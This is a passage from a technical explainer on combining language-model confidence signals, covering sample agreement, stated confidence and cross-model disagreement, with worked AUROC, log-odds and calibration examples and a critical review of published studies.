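A simple model of the two signals shows how much their overlap matters. It is an idealised illustration, and real signals fit it only roughly. Suppose a signal's values follow one normal distribution (a bell curve) among right answers and another among wrong answers. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the centre of the curve for right answers is higher by d, the *separation*. The difference between a randomly chosen right answer's score and a randomly chosen wrong one's then has mean d and variance 2, so

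AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to d = 0.95.

Now take two signals with the same d. Let ρ be their correlation within each group. It measures whether, among the right answers alone, those with higher agreement also tend to have higher stated confidence, and likewise among the wrong answers alone. Averaging the signals leaves the distance between the centres at d but reduces the variance from 1 to (1 + ρ)/2. The squared separation of the average is therefore

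d² × 2 / (1 + ρ)

Averaging two equally good signals works at least as well as any other weighting. If the signals are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the average has twice the squared separation of either one. The second signal adds nothing if they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1).

When the signals have different separations, d₁ and d₂, the separation of their plain average is (d₁ + d₂) / √(2 + 2ρ). The next table gives the AUROC for two equal signals and for a strong signal paired with a weak one. The last column uses the best nonnegative weights.

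| ρ | 0.75 and 0.75, averaged | 0.80 and 0.60, averaged | 0.80 and 0.60, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Averaging the unequal pair gives a lower AUROC than the stronger signal alone, even when the two are uncorrelated. At ρ = 0.5, it is 0.06 lower. For the average to beat a signal with an AUROC of 0.80, the other signal needs an AUROC above 0.64 at ρ = 0, 0.73 at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.775 at ρ = 0.8.

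Even with the best choice of weights, giving the weaker signal a positive weight helps only if ρ is less than d₂/d₁, which is 0.30 for this pair. At higher correlations, the best non-negative weight is zero. A negative weight could help in theory, but it would lower an answer's combined score for doing well on the weaker signal. When ρ is below d₂/d₁, the best weight depends on d₁, d₂ and ρ, and estimating them requires labelled answers.

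Medical statisticians have studied the same problem with risk factors instead of confidence signals. In *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, two simulated risk factors with individual AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.76 have a combined AUROC of 0.795 when their correlation ρ is −0.1, 0.777 when it is 0.1, and 0.770 when it is 0.2. The formula for the best weights gives the same three values.

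Combining agreement with stated confidence can work worse than using agreement alone. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026), agreement had an average AUROC of 0.615 for Mistral 7B across eight sets of questions, and the combination had 0.584. The combination did better on four sets and worse on four, but two of the losses were large. AUROC fell from 0.553 to 0.411 on questions about a conversation and from 0.711 to 0.510 on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents.

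The losses probably occurred because this model judged its own answers slightly worse than chance. The probability it gave to "True" had an average AUROC of 0.486. The size of the losses is uncertain, because each set had only 100 questions and Mistral got about 95 of the conversation questions right. Still, the result is a reason to check that a model's stated confidence predicts correctness better than chance before averaging it in.

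The normal model leaves out two features of real signals. With few samples, many answers tie for the highest agreement score. Language models also repeat some errors across samples, so wrong answers cluster at that score, where a normal distribution would put very few of them.

### Correlation in three reasoning models

Del and colleagues used a rank correlation called Kendall's τ to measure how much the two signals overlap in their three reasoning models. The measure compares how sample agreement and stated confidence order each pair of questions. τ is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

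In every domain, τ rose as the sample budget grew. It was lower in mathematics than in STEM or humanities, especially with few samples. The gains from combining the signals were larger where τ was lower, and were largest at two samples and in mathematics. Del and colleagues conclude that the signals capture different information early in sampling and then converge.

This fits the formula, but τ over all answers is not the correlation that the formula needs. Right answers tend to score high on both signals and wrong answers low on both, which makes the signals correlate over all answers even if they are unrelated within each group. In the normal model, two signals with the same separation d have

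overall correlation = (ρ + qd²) / (1 + qd²)

where q is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones. Here are two pairs of signals on a set of questions where half the answers are right.

| AUROC of each signal | ρ within each group | Correlation over all answers | AUROC of the average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.965 | 0.065 |
| 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

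The pair with the slightly higher overall correlation gains six times as much from combining the signals. How much one signal adds to the other depends only on their correlation within the right answers and within the wrong answers.

τ can therefore rise with the sample budget even if the two signals are not converging. More samples make both signals better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which raises the overall correlation. With the accuracies and AUROCs that Del and colleagues report for STEM, the normal model gives an overall correlation of 0.09 at K = 2 and 0.14 at K = 8 if ρ is 0 throughout. These are ordinary correlations rather than τ, but τ would move in the same direction. Calculating τ separately for right and wrong answers would show how much of the rise is real convergence, and Del and colleagues already have the data to do this.

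Until then, solving the formula for ρ gives a rough indirect check. At K = 8 in STEM, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.783, agreement 0.755 and their average 0.820, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3. The humanities figures give about 0.25. On the two large maths sets, ρ comes out at 0.09 for the MMLU-Pro questions and −0.02 for GSM8K. These estimates support the claim that the signals overlap least in mathematics, without relying on the noisy AIME results.

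The formula fails at K = 2. The STEM average AUROCs of the two signals are 0.758 and 0.666. If the signals were uncorrelated, combining them with ideal weights would give at most 0.794, but the measured AUROC is 0.802. A negative ρ could explain this, but a more likely cause is that agreement has many ties at K = 2 and stated confidence breaks them. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes normal distributions, which have no ties.

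### What a second model adds

Weighting the two signals differently can't expose the error of the model that answered Mercury five times and then marked Mercury correct, because both signals are at their maximum. Information from elsewhere can help. Kimia Hamidieh, interviewed for MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, gives the example of asking ChatGPT the same question repeatedly and always getting the same answer. If Claude or Gemini gives a different answer, that is a reason for doubt that can't come from ChatGPT's answers alone.

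Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, first estimated how well agreement alone could predict errors. They drew ten samples per question and used a natural language inference model to judge, for every pair, whether one answer follows from the other. They then trained a small neural network on labelled answers to predict errors from all the pairwise judgements. The network's AUROC estimates the highest AUROC any agreement score could achieve. On two question sets and three target models, the best existing agreement score came very close to this estimate.

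This ceiling applies to agreement alone. Xue and colleagues set stated confidence aside as often inaccurate, so their experiment doesn't rule out getting more information from a single model. Del and colleagues' results suggest that this is possible, at least for reasoning models.

Xue and colleagues then sampled ten answers from another model, the *verifier*, and measured how well they matched the first model's answers. This clearly raised the estimated ceiling. A suitably weighted average of agreement within the first model and agreement between the two models came close to the new ceiling. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, the largest AUROC gains over agreement within the first model alone averaged 0.10 on SQuAD, 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions.

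These gains are larger than the four points or so that stated confidence typically adds, but Llama 3 70B was the strongest model in the group. As Xue and colleagues point out, agreement with a verifier that is always right is the probability of being correct. BSDetector's chain-of-thought samples raised the same problem. Someone who can draw ten samples from a stronger model could just use its answer. More interestingly, weaker verifiers also helped. On TriviaQA, they improved error detection even when Llama 3 70B was the model under test, though only when they had a moderate influence on the score.

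Hamidieh and colleagues avoid the problem of a stronger verifier by using five models of similar size (7 to 9 billion parameters) from different developers. For each question, they measure how similar a model's answers are to one another and to the answers of all five models. Suppose one model's answers have a similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.55 to the group's. The model's own uncertainty is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and disagreement between models adds 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40, for a total of 0.45.

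Hamidieh and colleagues describe the total as a sum of two kinds of uncertainty, but the model's similarity to itself cancels out, leaving 1 − 0.55, which is the model's average disagreement with the group. The model's own consistency still has a small influence because the model is one of the five in the group.

The next table compares this score with the model's own agreement, using ten samples in each case. The first four rows are averages over the five models.

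| Questions | Agreement within one model | Agreement across models |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.582 | 0.733 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K | 0.617 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.557 |
| All ten question sets and five models pooled | 0.707 | 0.746 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| SimpleQA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The pooled gain is 0.039, about the same as from adding stated confidence in Del and colleagues' tests, though the models and questions differ. Pooling required no more generated text, but one graphics card took 392 seconds instead of 244 because it had to load five models in turn.

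The GSM8K row probably overstates the method's benefit. Hamidieh and colleagues measure similarity by embedding whole responses, which is a poor way to compare worked solutions that differ only in the final number. Studies that compare the final answers report AUROCs above 0.8 for agreement on the same problems, so the other models might add less to a better baseline.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested on TriviaQA whether the first model could do as well with more samples of its own, and conclude that it can't. Going from 5 samples to 20 raised the average AUROC of agreement only from 0.740 to 0.772, while one sample from each of the five models gave 0.886. This is convincing evidence that sampling several models helps more, but the size of the gain is less certain. Two samples from each model gave an average of 0.872 in this experiment but 0.817 in the main results, for what appears to be the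 same set-up, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The two papers differ on when to consult other models. To save computation, Xue and colleagues call the verifier only when agreement is moderate, reasoning that very high or very low agreement is usually reliable. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this skips errors the model repeats across samples. Among the 5% of answers with the highest self-agreement, they found that wrong answers disagreed with other models much more than right ones did, and this difference shrank as self-agreement fell.

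Xue and colleagues' own figures give the objection some support. They kept 70% of the maximum gain with calls to Llama 3 70B on only 40% to 49% of the questions, but keeping 95% took calls on 72% to 87%, which required a very wide middle band. Their rule is reasonable on a tight budget, but it suits someone who mainly fears confident errors less well, because it saves money by skipping the questions where those errors occur.

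Comparing a model with other models can also make the score worse. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five on GSM8K, at 69%, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. Some of the disagreement came from the weaker models' mistakes. Tasks with many acceptable answers cause a similar problem, since two good summaries of an article can differ.

Neither paper tests whether stated confidence still adds anything once a second model is available. It might for the bat-and-ball question, because a model that redoes the sum when assessing its own answer can catch the mistake without another model. For the hottest-planet question, even a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data may share errors, and a popular misconception is the kind of error they are most likely to share. If all five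 models answer Mercury, they agree as much as they would on the right answer.

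## When does a combination learned from labelled answers beat a fixed average?

A combination learned from labelled answers beats a fixed average when one signal predicts correctness much better than the other, or tends to be higher for wrong answers, provided there are enough labelled wrong answers to detect this. If agreement and stated confidence predict correctness about equally well, the fitted weights are nearly equal, and the learned score ranks answers in almost the same order as a plain average.

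The published evidence is mostly indirect. Xu and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they compared DirEAG, which fits its rule to labelled answers, with SteerConf, which applies a fixed rule. The fitted rule was better calibrated, but the fixed one usually had the higher AUROC. Other studies fit combiners to related signals, such as hedged wording or token probabilities, and most don't report results for a fixed average of the same inputs.

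### Adding evidence in log-odds

Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of questions right, so the odds that an answer is right are 7 to 3. Each answer comes with two yes-or-no signals: whether all the samples agree, and whether the model rates its answer as correct. The rates below are invented.

| Signal | Among right answers | Among wrong answers | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples unanimous | 80% | 40% | × 2 |
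| Samples split | 20% | 60% | × 1/3 |
| Verdict "correct" | 90% | 60% | × 1.5 |
| Any other verdict | 10% | 40% | × 1/4 |

By Bayes' rule, each signal multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two rates. Unanimous samples raise the odds from 7/3 to 14/3, a probability of 82.4%. The verdict "correct" then raises them to 7/1, a probability of 87.5%.

The second multiplication assumes that the signals are independent given correctness. This means that among the right answers, unanimity does not help predict the verdict, and the same holds among the wrong ones. If the verdict only repeated the first signal, it would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 82.4%.

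Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds of being right = ln(7/3) + ln 2 + ln 1.5 = 0.85 + 0.69 + 0.41 = 1.95 = ln 7

Logistic regression has the same form:

P(right) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

Here σ turns log-odds into a probability, x₁ is 1 for unanimous samples and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 otherwise. Fitting picks the b, w₁ and w₂ that make the observed marks most likely. In this example both weights are ln 6 ≈ 1.79, because each signal multiplies the odds by six when it changes from unfavourable to favourable.

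| Samples | Verdict | Fitted probability | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| unanimous | correct | 87.5% | 1.0 |
| unanimous | other | 53.8% | 0.5 |
| split | correct | 53.8% | 0.5 |
| split | other | 16.3% | 0.0 |

The regression produces better probabilities, but the order is the same as for the average, so the AUROC is too.

Learning changes the ranking when the signals differ in strength. Suppose the model gives the verdict "correct" to 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Then w₂ drops to 0.75. A unanimous answer with an unfavourable verdict has a 70% chance of being right, and a split answer with a favourable verdict has a 45% chance. The equal-weight average ties these two. But any fixed average that gives agreement more than half the weight would also rank the unanimous answer higher, so the labels are needed only to find out which signal is stronger.

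Real signals overlap, but logistic regression doesn't require them to be independent. It fits the weights jointly, so a signal that mostly repeats another gets little weight. In the normal model from the previous section, the fitted weights approach the best possible ones as the number of labels grows. Under that model, learning from labels can improve the ranking over a plain average only as much as the best weights do, which is not at all if the signals are equally good.

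### A form to use in practice

Agreement and stated percentages both run from 0 to 1, so they need converting before the regression can add them up as evidence:

log-odds of being right = b + w₁ logit(A′) + w₂ logit(V′) + w₃ logit(A′) logit(V′)

Converting stated percentages to log-odds is useful because it spreads out the crowded top of the scale. The step from 90% to 99% is 2.4 in log-odds, while the step from 50% to 59% is 0.36.

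Agreement of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so A′ is a smoothed version of it. If m of K samples give the answer, a common choice is A′ = (m + 0.5) / (K + 1). Five out of five becomes 0.917, which has log-odds of 2.40. Stated percentages also need a cap, such as 99%.

The last term is an *interaction*, which lets how much one signal counts depend on the other. A model that repeats an error will often judge it correct too. Suppose the verdict is "correct" for 90% of unanimous wrong answers and 40% of split ones, which is still 60% of wrong answers overall. If 90% of right answers get that verdict, whether unanimous or split, a unanimous answer has an 82.4% chance of being right whatever the verdict. A split answer has a 63.6% chance if the verdict is "correct" and 11.5% if it isn't. A regression without w₃ and a fixed average both have to apply the same shift for unanimous and split answers.

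Researchers have to test the weights on answers they didn't use to fit them. With few labels, they usually do this by *cross-validation*. They divide the answers into five parts, fit the weights on four, score the fifth, and repeat until they have scored every part. Most also add a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero.

### Signals that point the wrong way

Fitted weights beat a fixed average most clearly when a high value on one input is evidence against the answer. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) compared seven ways of building a confidence score for yes-or-no classification, using 25 pairings of nine models with three question sets. For some of the scores, they queried the model ten times per question, with either ten paraphrases of the prompt or ten hand-written sub-questions, and combined the replies by a plain average or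 by logistic regression.

They used PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, to measure how well the rankings separated "yes" cases from "no" cases. Its chance level is the share of positive cases, here 62% to 66%. The table gives averages over models.

| Questions | Sub-questions, averaged | Sub-questions, fitted | Paraphrases, averaged | Paraphrases, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.844 | 0.857 | 0.895 | 0.928 |
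| MNLI | 0.462 | 0.912 | 0.587 | 0.945 |
| PubMedQA | 0.813 | 0.835 | 0.847 | 0.890 |

On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, both averages are worse than chance. The positive class was "does not follow", but several sub-questions, such as how many words the sentences share, have high values when the sentence does follow. Regression learns negative weights for these. In a separate test, reversing their values by hand raised the average's score from 0.51 to 0.82, which was still below regression.

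The paraphrases should not have had this problem, because each reply had already been converted to a probability of the same class. Their collapse on MNLI suggests that some paraphrases reversed the question or that the conversion went wrong. The other two question sets better show what fitting adds when a higher value of every input favours the same class, and the gains there are 0.013 to 0.043.

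Even the fitted scores often failed to beat one stated percentage, which takes one call instead of ten. Regression on the paraphrases had a higher PR-AUC than the stated percentage in 9 of 25 pairs, and the average difference was zero. Regression on the sub-questions had a higher PR-AUC in 4 pairs and was 0.03 lower on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, regression on the paraphrases raised the PR-AUC by 0.153 on MNLI and lowered it by the same amount on PubMedQA.

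Sun and colleagues conclude that combining many queries helps weak models and can hurt strong ones. Their results for each pair support a narrower claim. For models below 85% accuracy, the gains from paraphrases come almost entirely from three models on MNLI. For models above 90%, the paraphrases raised PR-AUC by an average of only 0.004, while the sub-questions lowered it by 0.078.

Hedged wording can also be a misleading sign of whether an answer is false. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, fitted a logistic regression to two signals to predict false answers. The first was *semantic entropy*, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. It is 0 when all the samples mean the same thing, so it is roughly the reverse of agreement. The second was how much doubt the wording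 conveys, as in "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth"; no model stated a percentage. A second language model rated the doubt in every sample, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Hedged wording | Both, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| | PopQA | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
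| | NQ-Open | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 |
| | PopQA | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 |
| | PopQA | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

The combination has a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in every row, by 0.055 on average. Its average gain over the better of the two signals is 0.018.

Refusals probably explain some of this. Ji and colleagues count "I don't know" as not a hallucination, and Llama 3.1 refused 43% of the PopQA questions, Qwen 37% and Mistral 15%. When a model refuses a question every time, its semantic entropy is low and its wording is very hedged, so on these questions heavy hedging is a sign that the reply is not a false answer. Regression can learn this, whereas a fixed average that treats hedging as a sign of hallucination would score refusals as less trustworthy. But people deciding which answers to trust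 can recognise a refusal without a score, so the gain on actual answers may be smaller than the gain in the table.

Their version without sampling uses small linear models to predict both signals from the language model's hidden states (its internal activations) at the end of the question, before it starts writing. For Llama 3.1, the AUROC fell from 0.797 to 0.735 on TriviaQA, from 0.660 to 0.572 on NQ-Open, and from 0.757 to 0.748 on PopQA. Closed models don't expose their hidden states, so someone who sees only their text can't use this version.

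### Tuned weights against the best single score

A tuned combination that includes the best single score should at least match it, since it can put all its weight there, but in practice it often falls slightly short. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, used graded answers to tune a weighted average of up to ten scores, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, 15 extra samples per question, and five-fold cross-validation. The scores were six measures of agreement, two of token probability, and two verdicts of the kind BSDetector uses, one from the model itself and one from another model.

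The table gives their results for Gemini 1.0 Pro as F1 scores, which balance the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of right answers that are accepted. For each type of confidence score, it shows the one that did best on each question set.

| Questions | Best agreement score | Best token-probability score | Best verdict | Tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
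| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that the tuned average typically does better than its components. In this table it beats the best component on one set, ties on two and loses on three. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the best agreement score is picked in hindsight and varies between sets. Still, a user who chose a good agreement score would have done about as well without tuning.

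The verdicts were very weak here. On SVAMP, the better verdict had an AUROC of 0.51, against 0.88 for the best agreement score. An equal-weight average would have been worse for including them, and tuning could avoid this by giving them almost no weight. But these models are old, and newer ones may judge their answers better.

They also tried logistic regression and found that most of the single scores outperformed it, though they give no figures. This is odd, since regression can put most of its weight on one score, just as a weighted average can. Ten heavily overlapping inputs or a poor set-up could explain it, but the result still shows that fitting a combiner doesn't guarantee an improvement.

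In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of using labels with more recent models, including GPT-5.4. Both use token probabilities, which some companies return along with the text, as the second signal instead of stated confidence.

- The *gated* method uses semantic entropy when ten samples fall into more than one group of meanings. When all ten mean the same, it switches to a logistic regression on token probabilities.
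- The *stacked* method fits one logistic regression to both signals for every question.

The gate deals with repeated errors, where semantic entropy is 0 and can't flag them. Depending on the question set, between 39% and 99% of the questions with false answers had samples that all meant the same. But unlike a weighted average, the gate switches between two scales, entropy and the regression's probability that the answer is false. A nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.33, so it ranks as less doubtful than a unanimous answer to which the regression gives a 60% chance of being false. For GPT-5.4, the gated method had an AUROC of 0.41 on financial summaries, which is worse than chance.

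Stacking did better than the gated method. Across 26 combinations of model and question set, a stacked method led or tied for the lead in 11, the gated method in 3, and scores that need no training labels in 13 (one tie counts twice). The best stacked variant was within 0.05 of the leader in 20 of the 26, but choosing the best of three variants in hindsight raises that figure. On GPT-5.4, the newest model in the test, scores that need no training labels led or tied on six of seven question sets. On every question set, the leader's confidence interval overlapped at least one rival's.

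### How many labels, and how many wrong answers

The number of wrong answers in the labelled set matters more than the total number of labels, because the regression sets each signal's weight from how its values differ between right and wrong answers. If 100 labelled answers include 10 wrong ones, the measured AUROC of a signal whose true AUROC is 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.09, so it could easily come out at 0.5, which is chance. With 50 wrong answers in 500, the standard error is about 0.04. Collecting 50 wrong answers takes about 170 labels if the model is right 70% of the time, 500 at 90%, and 2,500 at 98%.

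Sun and colleagues found that a quarter of their training data, roughly 155 to 175 labelled examples, gave nearly the same performance as the full set. They also needed at least 40 labelled examples to correct the probabilities afterwards. Their rarer class made up more than a third of the examples, so the smaller training set contained over 50 cases of it. Someone using a model with 95% accuracy would need over 1,000 labelled answers to include as many wrong ones.

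Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed figures on training size in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*. They measured agreement by sampling the original prompt repeatedly and by altering it, for example by translating the text into French and back, reordering its sentences, or repeating one of them. They combined 11 such measurements with a logistic regression. The results below are averages over four models and four question sets.

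| Labelled answers | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.851 | 0.049 |
| 500 | 0.863 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.879 | 0.033 |

Cutting the labels from 1,000 to 250 lowers AUROC by 0.028, about as much as a second signal often adds. The loss should be smaller with two inputs than with 11.

With 1,000 labels, the regression beat the best of seven baselines by 0.07 on average. Much of that gain may come from the altered prompts. The study didn't test a fixed average of the same 11 measurements, so the share due to fitting is unknown. It used stated confidence, averaged over five requests, only as a baseline, although this was the strongest baseline for GPT-4 on all four sets and would have been an obvious twelfth input.

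Adding inputs also makes overfitting more likely. When Pedapati and colleagues added the words of the prompt as hundreds of extra inputs, results improved very little and sometimes got worse. Pawar and colleagues had between 154 and 200 labelled answers for six of their sets but only 30 for the seventh, where each fit used 24 answers and up to 15 inputs. For GPT-5.4, three stacked methods that differ only in how they measure disagreement had AUROCs of 0.625, 0.675 and 0.725, so choosing among them is close to guesswork.

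### Do fitted weights carry over?

Learned weights carry over fairly well between models on the same questions. In 48 pairings of models, Pedapati and colleagues fitted a regression to one model's answers and applied it to the other's. AUROC was on average 0.019 lower than with a regression fitted to the second model, and at worst 0.08 lower.

That covers only ranking. The intercept b depends on the first model's accuracy, so the probabilities can be badly wrong for another model even if the order is right. In the worked example, the two favourable signals multiply the odds by 3, which gives 87.5% at a base accuracy of 70%. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the same signals give odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Refitting b alone corrects this and takes far fewer labels than refitting everything.

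Transfer to other kinds of question is less certain. Pedapati and colleagues expect it to be harder, partly because some question sets supply a passage to read and others don't. Their fitted weights differ between the two kinds. The most useful measurement was how similar the answers stayed when the sentences were reordered on SQuAD, which supplies a passage, and plain repeated sampling on TriviaQA, which doesn't. Pawar and colleagues say they didn't test transfer.

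A change in the number of samples also makes the fitted weights unreliable. With the smoothing above, a unanimous answer has log-odds of 1.61 at K = 2, 2.40 at K = 5 and 3.71 at K = 20. A weight fitted at five samples therefore gives over 50% more credit to a unanimous answer at 20, whether or not that answer is more likely to be correct. The temperature matters for the same reason. On AmbigQA, the stacked methods had an average AUROC of 0.700 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.461 at 1.2. On HotpotQA, the higher temperature gave the better average, 0.706 against 0.634. A developer who updates the model, the prompt or the sampling settings should expect to refit the weights.

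### When to keep the fixed average

With fewer than about 50 labelled wrong answers, a fixed average is safer as long as both signals are known to do better than chance. A useless signal given equal weight can do real damage to the combined score, as Mistral 7B's self-assessments did in tests by Hamidieh and colleagues. Checking that each signal beats chance takes far less data than estimating three or four weights well, because a strongly misleading signal shows up even in a small sample.

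A fixed average is also the better choice when the questions keep changing, or when the labelled ones differ from those the system will receive. The learned weights are then fitted to the wrong questions, and nobody will notice until new labels arrive. Using fixed weights sacrifices little, since Del and colleagues found that AUROC was nearly flat over a wide range of weights.

Fitting makes more sense for a stable system that answers one type of question many times a day, especially if the signals are unequal or the score must serve as a probability. A compromise is to fit only the weight β, as one group did by cross-validation on LIAR, a set of fact-checked political statements. Fitting one number instead of four reduces the risk of overfitting, and a β close to 0 or 1 suggests that one of the signals isn't helping.

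## Can the combined score be read as a probability?

A combined score runs from 0 to 1, but it isn't the probability that an answer is right. It combines the share of samples that agree with the model's stated confidence, and neither is calculated from how often the model is correct. When all the samples agree and the model states 95% confidence, the equal-weight average is 0.975, whether the model gets 97% of such questions right or 40%. The score may still rank answers well, but finding out how often answers that score 0.975 are correct requires grading a set of answers and comparing the grades with the scores.

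### Two reasons the scale is unreliable

An answer's combined score depends on the number of samples, K. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 60% of the time and always states 90% confidence in it. If the scored answer is one of the K samples, it always agrees with itself, and each of the other K − 1 samples agrees with it 60% of the time, so its average agreement is (1 + 0.6(K − 1)) / K.

| K | Average agreement | Combined score, equal weights |
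|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The model is the same in every row, but a rule that accepts scores above 0.8 would, on average, accept this answer at K = 2 and reject it at K = 5. BSDetector avoids this particular shift because it compares its samples with a separate reference answer.

The average of the two signals can be miscalibrated even if each signal is perfectly calibrated. In the worked example from the previous section, an answer with unanimous samples has an 82.4% chance of being right, and an answer with the verdict "correct" has a 77.8% chance. The average is 80.1%, but an answer with both has an 87.5% chance. When both signals are unfavourable, the average is 40.3% and the true chance is 16.3%. Averaging therefore pulls scores towards the middle. Real signals are often overconfident, so this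 pull can offset some of the overconfidence, but the size of the offset isn't known in advance.

### GPT-4 on political statements

The main study of calibration for combined scores is Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024), *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*. They used LIAR, a set of nearly 13,000 short political statements rated for truth on a six-point scale, and reduced the ratings to true or false. GPT-4 wrote an analysis of each statement and then rated its truth from 0 to 100. The model's verdicts were right 67% of the time.

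To measure agreement, the researchers sampled ten ratings per statement at temperature 1 and summarised them with six measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For stated confidence, they showed GPT-4 its own analysis and rating in a second prompt and asked how certain it was, from 0 to 100. They combined the two in a weighted average, as BSDetector does, and tuned the weight by four-fold cross-validation.

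| Measure | What it computes from the ten ratings | Weight | ECE alone | ECE combined | Brier alone | Brier combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | share with the most common rating | 0.4 | 0.226 | 0.119 | 0.303 | 0.324 |
| SelfCheckGPT | share that match the rating at temperature 0 | 0.7 | 0.179 | 0.119 | 0.354 | 0.330 |
| PredClassMargin | gap between the most and least common ratings | 0.4 | 0.267 | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.316 |
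| SampleAvgDev | average distance from 50 | 0.9 | 0.139 | 0.076 | 0.291 | 0.334 |
| Norm. std | standard deviation | 0.8 | 0.361 | 0.112 | 0.421 | 0.322 |
| Deviation-Sum | total distance from their mean | 0.6 | 0.376 | 0.133 | 0.423 | 0.321 |

Stated confidence alone had an ECE of 0.260 and a Brier score of 0.319. Rivera and colleagues conclude that combining largely outperforms either signal. This is true for ECE, where all six combined scores beat both of their parts. But combining worsened the Brier score for three of the six, and only the combination with PredClassMargin beat stated confidence alone on that measure.

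ECE doesn't measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, so it can fall while the Brier score rises. Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions, all correctly, and 50 hard ones, 20 of them correctly. A score of 0.8 for the easy answers and 0.6 for the hard ones has an ECE of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.16. Giving every answer 0.7, the overall accuracy, lowers the ECE to 0 and raises the Brier score to 0.21. Moving scores part of the way towards the average accuracy has a milder version of the same effect. On LIAR, the stated confidences were too high, mostly between 70% and 90%. The agreement score is probably too low, because ratings on a 0–100 scale rarely match exactly, and even 85 and 90 count as disagreement. Averaging the two brings the score closer to the average accuracy of 67%.

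That can't be the whole explanation, however. Assigning every verdict a confidence of 0.67 would give a Brier score of 0.221, better than any in the table, so pulling scores all the way to the average would have improved the Brier scores.

Averaging can't have produced the increases either. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the Brier score of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the two Brier scores. For SampleAvgDev, this limit is 0.9 × 0.291 + 0.1 × 0.319 = 0.294, but the published figure is 0.334. The published scores for Self-consistency and PredClassMargin also exceed their limits of 0.313 and 0.312. Either the statements or the rescaling differed between the experiments, or some of the figures are wrong. This also makes the ECE results less trustworthy.

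The best ECE, 0.076, is also weak evidence about agreement, because SampleAvgDev measures how far GPT-4's ratings are from 50, which makes it a form of stated confidence. Ten ratings of 95 score 45 before rescaling, and so do five ratings of 95 and five of 5, although the second set is evenly split on whether the statement is true. The combined score gives this measure a weight of 0.9, so it is mostly one kind of stated confidence averaged over ten samples, with a small contribution from another kind.

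The model was the March 2023 version of GPT-4. With the same prompt, the June 2023 version was right only 57% of the time and gave no number for 22% of the statements. A scale fitted to the March version would have been wrong for the June version.

### Calibration results from 2026

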